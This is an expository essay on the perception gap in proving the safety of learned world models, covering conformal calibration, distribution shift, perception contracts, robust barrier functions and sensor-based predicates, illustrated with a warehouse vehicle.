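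A formal proof has no such gap, because it covers each case it applies to. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) deliberately give up this coverage to reduce computation. An existing method certifies for each image that small changes will not alter its classification, but it needs 1,950 runs of the network per image. They replace it with a check that needs one run and may wrongly approve up to 5% of images on average. In their main test, the measured error was 2.3%. They state that the 5% limit is not guaranteed for any particular image, class or subgroup.

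Earlier work, which Barber and colleagues build on, showed that no method can guarantee the rate for every individual case without assumptions about the data. For continuous data, the predicted ranges would have to be infinitely wide on average, making them uninformative, much like a probe that always reports "unsafe".

Barber and colleagues therefore considered a weaker guarantee, which covers every group that makes up at least a share g of the population. A simple way to get it is to keep the overall miss rate at or below d × g. No such group can then have a miss rate above d, because its misses alone would exceed the total allowed. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 2% for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the unsafe cases, the engineers would calibrate to 0.2% overall, which takes at least 499 cases. The paper's main theorem is that no method can do substantially better.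 The theorem concerns the width of predicted ranges, not yes-or-no verdicts, but the simple method also works for a probe.

When the researchers in the maze study tightened the miss rate from 2% to 0.2%, the filter refused more safe actions. The share of safe actions refused rose from 30% to 67% with the planner's encoder and from 16% to 28% with the safety encoder.

It is easier to guarantee the rate for a few groups chosen in advance. The engineers could collect at least 49 unsafe cases each of people standing, crouching, sitting and half hidden by a pallet, and calculate a threshold for each group. They cannot rely on the probe to identify which group a new case belongs to, so they would use the highest of these thresholds for every case. That keeps the miss rate for each group at or below 2%, but the guarantee does not cover a person lying on the floor, who belongs to none of the groups.

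The engineers also cannot avoid choosing groups by treating every neighbourhood in latent space as a group. Barber and colleagues prove that the number of labelled cases has to grow with the variety of groups. For all ball-shaped neighbourhoods in a latent space of 544 dimensions, a method with 271 or fewer labelled cases does no better than the simple one. Newer methods offer guarantees for a family of groups or shifts specified beforehand. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) tested one of these methods, by Gibbs and colleagues, and found its prediction sets significantly larger than necessary. For a probe, larger prediction sets would mean more false alarms.

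### When the cases in use differ from the calibration cases

If the engineers know how conditions will change, they can correct the calibration by weighting. Tibshirani and colleagues weight each calibration case by how many times more common that kind of case is in use than in the calibration data. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. Prediction intervals calibrated to be right 90% of the time were right only 82.2% of the time after a shift in the test conditions. With the correct weights, they were right 90.8% of the time.

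Weighting makes the sample less informative. Suppose that 90 of the engineers' 100 unsafe cases come from the day shift and ten from the night shift, but that half of the unsafe cases in use will occur at night. The day cases get a weight of 0.56 and the night cases a weight of 5. A common formula for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which here gives 36. The minimum sample size changes too. Without weights, a new case makes up 1/(n + 1) of the total, and this share must be at most d. With weights, a new night case makes up 5/105 of the total, or 4.8%, so no threshold can guarantee a miss rate of 2%. The probe would have to report "unsafe" all night.

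In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) applied weighting to a world model that stays the same while its robot changes behaviour. They resampled 192 recorded transitions from a real robot arm so that large movements, which the model predicted less well, were more common in use than in calibration. Under the strongest shift, error limits calibrated to hold 90% of the time held only 55.0% of the time. Exact weights restored this to 91.0% and weights estimated by a classifier to 90.9%, but weighting reduced the effective sample size from 500 to 73. Mittal and Gupta also prove that wrong weights lower the guarantee by no more than the distance between the real conditions and those the weights describe.

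This only works if the calibration data contain every kind of case that will occur, and if cases with the same input lead to the same range of outcomes as before. An encoder that drops information can violate the second condition. If the maze had more blocks, the planner's latent states might look much the same while more of the actions became hazards. Weights based on those latent states would then be close to 1 and correct almost nothing.

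A planner adds a further difficulty, because the engineers may use the calibration results to choose which control policy to run. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, explain that choosing the most ambitious policy that still looks safe favours policies whose risk happens to be underestimated in the data, which voids the guarantee. Their method starts from a policy known to be safe and limits how many times more likely the new policy may be than the safe one to take any action. It raises this limit step by step and stops before the estimated risk, with a safety margin, exceeds the user's tolerance. They prove that the average risk then stays within the tolerance, provided the environment does not change. In the warehouse, the safe policy could be a slow driving program. If that program never takes the short cut past the packing bay, any limit on the ratio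 also rules it out for the new policy, so the vehicle could improve only by doing more often what the slow program already does sometimes.

Other methods recalibrate after every policy change and add a margin for the next one. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that a conformal threshold is valid only for the policy that produced its calibration data. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), the margin is the largest difference between the old and new policies, multiplied by a constant that bounds how much the score can change per unit of difference, so smaller updates need smaller margins. The engineers would have to know this constant for real workers, who might step aside for a slow vehicle but fail to notice a fast one.

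## Whether the perception gap has been closed, narrowed or only moved

Engineers faced the perception gap long before anyone probed a world model, because self-driving cars and robots already used trained networks to find people in camera images. A safety proof can rely on such a detector instead of a probe. The two kinds of proof differ in useful ways, but both depend on a learned step from images to "person".

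### The same proof with an ordinary detector

Suppose the warehouse engineers buy a person detector, which takes a camera image and returns the position of everyone it finds. They add a hand-written motion rule, for example that nobody walks faster than 2 metres per second. Under this rule, a worker can be anywhere within 2 metres of the reported position after one second, and within 4 metres after two. The verifier tries to prove that the vehicle stays outside this growing circle.

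| | Proof with a detector | Proof with a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the predicate | An image (921,600 numbers) | A latent state (a few hundred numbers) |
| Source of the future | Hand-written motion rule | Latent dynamics |
| Learned parts | Detector | Encoder, latent dynamics, probe |
| Labels | Plentiful for people, scarce for unusual concepts | A new set for each concept, on images suited to this encoder |

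The smaller input makes the probe much easier to analyse than a network that reads whole images. A verifier can find a linear probe's lowest score over a box of inputs by going through its weights once. But this is only because the analysis starts after the encoder. An analysis that covers images must include the encoder, which takes 921,600 numbers as input.

The probe's main advantage is that the same predicate works on any number of predicted futures. If a planner compares 10,000 routes of twenty steps each, the probe judges 200,000 predicted latent states. For a linear probe with 544 weights, this takes about 109 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in under a second. A detector would need a predicted image of each state. Some world models can generate these images, but the verdict would then also depend on their quality.

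The probe also covers concepts for which nobody has a usable motion rule, such as sweets sliding out of an open bag, as well as those with simple rules, such as a speed limit for walking. The latent dynamics may also be less conservative than a growing circle, since they can predict that a worker stacking boxes will probably stay there.

The availability of labels favours a detector for common concepts such as "person" and a probe for rare ones such as "spill", because a probe needs labels only to train a small classifier on top of an encoder that learns from unlabelled recordings. If the engineers retrain the encoder, they can encode the same labelled images again and fit a new probe.

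The basic premise stays the same. Put the encoder and the probe together and write

D(o) = l(E(o)).

This D takes an image and outputs whether a person is in the way, so it is a detector. A bought detector has to meet the same soundness condition, and nobody can prove that either detector meets it, because there is still no formula for the camera or for "person".

### Only moved, or moved and made smaller

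The gap has arguably only moved, because the engineers started with an unproved image classifier and ended with another one, now split into an encoder and a probe. They have also added new ways to fail. The encoder may discard information about the worker, because its training did not reward keeping it, and the latent dynamics may predict the wrong future. *Towards Safe World Models* observes that latent states may compress or merge information about hazards and are difficult to audit. It does not present explicit object models as a solution, since they depend on detection and tracking and may miss rare or hidden objects.

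One can accept the identity and still argue that the gap has become smaller as well as moved, because a probe may need fewer labels. An encoder trained on thousands of hours of driving may already separate people from shelving. A few hundred labels might then produce a lower miss rate than they would for a network that had to learn from pixels.

An experiment could decide between the two views for a particular system. The engineers would train a probe on the frozen encoder and a detector on raw images, using the same labelled images. They would set both to the same false-alarm rate, then count the unsafe cases each missed, including kinds absent from training. If the probe missed fewer than the detector, the gap would be smaller for present images; otherwise it would only have moved. To extend a smaller gap to a proof about the future, the engineers would also have to show that the probe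 misses no more unsafe cases on predicted latent states than on present images, including states a planner selects.

In the maze experiment, the separate safety encoder, trained on labels, distinguished most of the scene pairs that the planner's encoder confused, so using the planner's latent state made the gap wider than necessary. The hot-wax robot needed an infrared camera before its latent state contained the temperature. Both results suggest that engineers can narrow the gap by training the encoder on safety labels or adding the missing sensor, and that adding a probe to an existing latent state does not narrow it alone.

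### Perception contracts

Another approach is to assume that perception will make errors and work out which errors the system can tolerate. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with an imprecise speedometer. A driver who knows that the speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by keeping the reading 5 below the limit.

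*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) divides a safety proof into two parts. Both rely on a perception contract, which is a set of allowed pairs, each consisting of a true state and the network's estimate of it. The first part shows that the system stays safe if the network's estimates always meet the contract, and automated solvers can check this. The second part would have to show that the estimates do always meet it. Astorga and colleagues say that nobody can prove this formally, because "there is no formal specification of which images correspond to which groundtruth" (the true state).

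In the warehouse, suppose the vehicle drives at 1.5 metres per second towards a worker who is standing still. It needs 2 metres to stop, and it brakes whenever the estimated distance is below 3 metres. It covers 15 centimetres between decisions, so it must brake if the true distance is below 2.15 metres. The contract is

if the true distance is below 2.15 metres, the estimate is below 3 metres.

Close to the worker, the estimate can therefore be up to 85 centimetres too high. At a true distance of 8 metres, any estimate is acceptable. This requirement is weaker than general accuracy, and the engineers can use it to decide where to concentrate their tests.

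Real contracts are harder to find because the tolerable error depends on several variables at once. Astorga and colleagues search for them with a program that proposes a contract as a decision tree, which includes all the acceptable estimates in the training data. A solver then looks for a pair of true state and estimate that the tree allows but that would make the system unsafe. If it finds one, the program adds the pair as a counterexample and builds a new tree.

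The researchers tested the method on a simulated vehicle that follows a lane using LaneNet, a network that detects lane markings. They divided the training data, 24,144 pairs of true and estimated positions and angles, into 40 regions. The vehicle's speed could vary between 2.5 and 3 metres per second. With the more detailed of two ways of describing the errors, the program found a contract for every region. This took about 5 minutes on average in regions where all the training estimates were acceptable, and about 15 minutes in the others. Sometimes the solver returned only false counterexamples, and in those cases the researchers accepted the contract without a complete proof.

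They also tested how often the contracts correctly sorted estimates from new simulated drives into acceptable and unacceptable ones. In regions where all the training estimates were acceptable, a contract sorted 99.9% correctly. In the other regions, it sorted 80% or 89% correctly, depending on how it described the errors. These figures measure the contracts' accuracy, not LaneNet's. LaneNet often failed when the vehicle was at the edge of the road and facing outward, and the controller then steered the vehicle off the road.

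A contract can also expose an error that has not yet caused harm. In one test image, LaneNet detected two lanes where there were three, so the vehicle kept its heading when it should have steered right. The error was harmless at low speed, and a monitor that tracked only the vehicle's position would have raised no alarm. The contract flagged the estimate because the same error would be dangerous at a higher speed.

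This kind of monitoring requires the true state, which a vehicle in ordinary use does not know. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) therefore reverse the contract. A trained network computes the set of true states that could have produced each estimate, and the controller acts on the riskiest state in that set. In tests on simulated cruise control in different weather, the correction kept the vehicle safe in 33 of 45 scenarios in which the uncorrected system had become unsafe. In those 33, the vehicle took only 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 failures to sets that left out the true state. The proof requires the sets to include it, but nobody can establish formally that they do.

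Every contract also covers a limited range of conditions. For automatic landing systems, *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) notes that the camera's estimates depend on lighting direction and lens flare as well as the aircraft's position. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, use contracts to find the range of conditions in which such a system remains stable. An operator who can measure those conditions could use the result to decide when not to fly.

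### Barriers with a margin for perception error

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) builds a tolerance for perception error into the controller. A barrier function limits how fast the safety score h may fall. Because the controller has only an estimate of the state, Dean, Taylor and colleagues tighten this limit by a margin that accounts for the largest possible error in the estimate, ε.

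For example, suppose the warehouse vehicle has to stay at least half a metre from a fixed shelf. Let h be the distance to the shelf minus 0.5 metres, and let the barrier condition limit the speed to h metres per second. At an estimated distance of 2 metres, the vehicle may drive at up to 1.5 metres per second. If the estimate can be wrong by 0.2 metres, the robust condition lowers the limit to 1.3 metres per second, which is what the ordinary condition would allow if the shelf were really only 1.8 metres away. In more complex systems, the margin also grows with the size of the command, because an error in the estimated state can distort the predicted effect of a strong command.

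Dean and colleagues also derive the largest perception error at each state for which a safe command is certain to exist. This gives the engineers a target for training. To connect the target to an amount of data, the researchers use a simplified model in which the error at a given state is at most

Lγ + σ/√N.

N is the number of training examples within a distance γ of that state, and L and σ are constants. If Lγ is 0.05 and σ is 0.6, keeping the error below 0.2 requires more than 16 nearby examples, and keeping it below 0.1 requires more than 144. The engineers should therefore collect most of their labels where the tolerance is smallest.

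The researchers tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. They trained a model on 800 labelled images to estimate the Segway's position and tilt, and set ε to 0.2. With an ordinary barrier, the Segway left its safe range, even though the estimates were never off by more than 0.183. With the robust barrier, it stayed safe. However, the largest error in that run was 0.201, slightly more than the theorem allows, so ε was an assumption rather than a proved limit.

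Dean and colleagues point out that the theorem requires a limit on the error at every state, while machine-learning theory mostly provides limits on the average error. The theorem also assumes that each image determines the state uniquely, which rules out mixed fibers. A worker hidden behind a pallet violates this assumption, because the image is the same whether or not he is there.

Perception contracts and robust barriers both suit quantities whose estimates can be slightly wrong, such as a lane position, a tilt or the distance to a shelf. They help less when the system must detect whether a person is present at all. A safety margin can absorb a 20-centimetre error in a worker's position. But if the detector misses the worker, the estimated distance to the nearest person may jump from 2 metres to the 10 metres of the next visible person, and no practical margin covers an 8-metre error.

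### Latent variables with physical meanings

Designers can also train the world model so that some of the numbers in the latent state are physical quantities. If the 37th number is the distance to the shelf in metres, the predicate "closer than one metre" becomes the formula z₃₇ < 1, and nobody has to train a separate probe.

Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, give a definition of such models. There must be a map v from the latent state to the physical state, and the two ways of predicting the next physical state must agree:

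v(f(z)) = f_phys(v(z)).

The left side predicts in latent space and then reads off the physical state, while the right side reads off the physical state first and then applies the true physics. For a vehicle at 4 metres moving at 1.5 metres per second, both should give 4.15 metres after a tenth of a second. The requirement covers both the latent dynamics and the reading, so it would also expose a world model that stores a quantity but does not use it in its forecasts.

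Peper and colleagues tested their principles on two simple simulations, a lunar lander and a cart balancing a pole. Each latent state had 64 numbers, and training tied the first few to physical quantities. One principle is to use any available labels, even incomplete ones. When the labels contained only positions and angles, the researchers estimated velocities from them and added these as labels, which improved the predictions at every horizon they tested. Another principle is to draw each part of the predicted image with a separate small network, so that a verifier has less to analyse at a time. This reduced the size of the image-drawing networks by 28% for the cart and 78% for the lander, but raised the average squared error of the images by 81% and 63%.

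A labelled latent number is still a learned reading. The number z₃₇ is the output of a linear probe with a weight of 1 on one number and 0 on all the others, and the encoder now does the computation that a more complex probe would have done. Labelling the latent gives its error a unit, so engineers can compare z₃₇ with tape-measure readings, find that it is off by up to 10 centimetres in their tests, and set ε to 0.1 metres in a robust barrier. They still have to assume that the error stays within that bound in new situations. Peper and colleagues say that formally measuring the gap between the model and the real world remains an open problem.

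This approach suits positions, speeds and angles, which are measured in units. The position of a person's body could be one of the numbers, but the encoder would first have to identify the body as a person's, and "person" is a category with no unit of measurement.

### Measured quantities

For some predicates, engineers can replace the learned probe with a sensor. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest surface, and a thermometer measures temperature. Neither needs labelled images, because physics and calibration connect the signal to the quantity.

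A measurement covers only the present, so a proof about the future still needs a model. *Reduced-Order Models* (Ghosh, 2026) points to older work on controlling the temperature of buildings and other facilities. Engineers described the temperatures as a weighted sum of a few fixed patterns taken from measurements. The weights serve as a latent state, and the model predicts how they change with the equipment settings. Unlike most learned world models, this one has a mathematical bound on its prediction error.

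The bound makes the safety predicate simple to check. Suppose the average temperature at some point in a room is 22°C, two patterns have the values 2 and −0.5 there, and the predicted weights are 3 and 4. The predicted temperature is 22 + (3 × 2) + (4 × −0.5) = 26°C. If the error is at most 1.5°C, the real temperature is at most 27.5°C, so we can show that it is under a 30°C limit without using a probe.

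When engineers need a learned world model anyway, sensors can supply its labels. At each decision, a laser scanner on the warehouse vehicle could record whether an object is closer than one metre. At 288,000 labels per eight-hour day, the vehicle would collect three million in about eleven days. Three million independent decisions without a false-safe error would support the rate of one in a million per step that seemed out of reach with human labels. Consecutive readings are far from independent, so the real test would take much longer, but nobody would have to label images by hand.

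The remaining assumption is that the sensor detects what matters. A scanner that sweeps one horizontal plane at ankle height will miss a shelf that juts out at chest height. Engineers understand such failures well enough to look for them, for example by checking the scanner's field of view against a drawing of the vehicle.

### Symbolic and causal world models

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, the agent continuously checks its learned model against the real environment by estimating how far the predictions of its symbolic summary differ from reality. The example is also a delivery robot in a warehouse. After training in the main corridor, the robot discovers a shortcut that it has rarely used. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the shortcut has forklift traffic that was missing from the model's data. The verifier should mark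 the route as uncertified because confidence in the model is too low there.

The measure of error could also help with fibers. One family of measures treats two situations as equivalent only if they bring the same rewards and lead to equivalent situations. If a collision lowers the reward, merging a safe scene with an unsafe one counts as an error. But something still has to detect the collision, and the agent can detect the error only if it has data from both scenes. The paper sets out a research agenda rather than a finished system, and it acknowledges that current estimates of the error are conservative and often assume unchanging data. The approach best suits predicates that a program can record without human judgment, such as "the corridor is blocked" or "the package has arrived".

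*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (2026), by Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti of the University of York and four co-authors, proposes a model that engineers write explicitly. The model combines logical constraints, probabilities and causal relations to describe the conditions in which a system can operate safely, and the paper illustrates it by analysing driving hazards. In a later article, Zou explained that causes matter because, although a predictive model may learn that poor visibility accompanies collisions, a safety engineer needs to know how worsening visibility affects the risk.

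In the warehouse, such a model could represent how dust on the lens shortens the distance at which the detector finds people, and how that distance limits the safe speed. If the vehicle needs 2 metres to stop and dust cuts the detection distance from 6 metres to 1.5, it must slow down. Zou and colleagues describe their method as a way to close the "semantic gap" between a general wish for safety and precise requirements for a complex environment. The perception gap is a different problem, because it lies between pixels and "person". A causal model can include the rate at which the detector misses people in dusty conditions, but that rate has to come from tests of the detector.

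These models therefore suit predicates about operating conditions, such as visibility, speed and sensor state. A vehicle could use them to check the premises of its proof. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) recommends such checks and says the system should gather more information, hand over the decision or refuse to act when current evidence does not support a premise.

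### From distance to harm

How much of the gap remains depends on the predicate.

| Predicate | How engineers can establish it | What they still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Within one metre of an object | Laser scanner and a braking model | The scanner registers the object |
| Hotter than 72°C | Infrared camera or thermometer | The sensor is accurate and points at the right place |
| Too far from the centre of the lane | Camera estimate with a contract or a robust barrier | The error stays within the tolerated range |
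| Within one metre of a tagged worker | Radio tag | Every worker wears a working tag |
| Within one metre of a person | Trained detector or probe | The detector or probe misses nobody |
| A person has been harmed | Human judgment | The judgment is right, and a classifier trained on it extends to new cases |

A sensor with known physics nearly closes the gap for distance and temperature. Contracts and robust barriers reduce the gap for lane position to whether a measurable error stays within a limit. A tag narrows the gap for "person" by changing the predicate to "person with a tag", so the proof does not cover a visitor without one.

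No instrument measures whether someone has been "harmed". Harm also can't be reliably inferred from contact, because a light touch on the sleeve does no harm and a worker can twist an ankle jumping aside without being touched. Some harms are not physical. Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that the unforeseen effects of AI systems fall on people's social lives as much as on the physical world. A world model meant to prevent them would therefore also have to represent social relations and what people think.

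Worden wants engineers to build such a model from explicit symbols and ordinary software, because he believes nobody can extrapolate reliably from tests of a large neural network. He compares the network to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Even if 120 test multiplications come out right, the next one may be wrong. Similarly, a probe that passes its tests may still be unsound, though a verifier can prove other general properties of a network that small. But explicit symbols would not settle what counts as harm either. Someone would have to define when a remark humiliates a person or when a delay damages a patient's health, and connect those definitions to sensor data.

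Engineers usually avoid the problem by proving something narrower. They can limit the vehicle's speed and the force of its bumper, both of which they can measure, and rely on medical evidence about which impacts injure people. The proof then covers speed and force rather than harm, so people have to judge separately whether the limits are strict enough and which harms they leave out.
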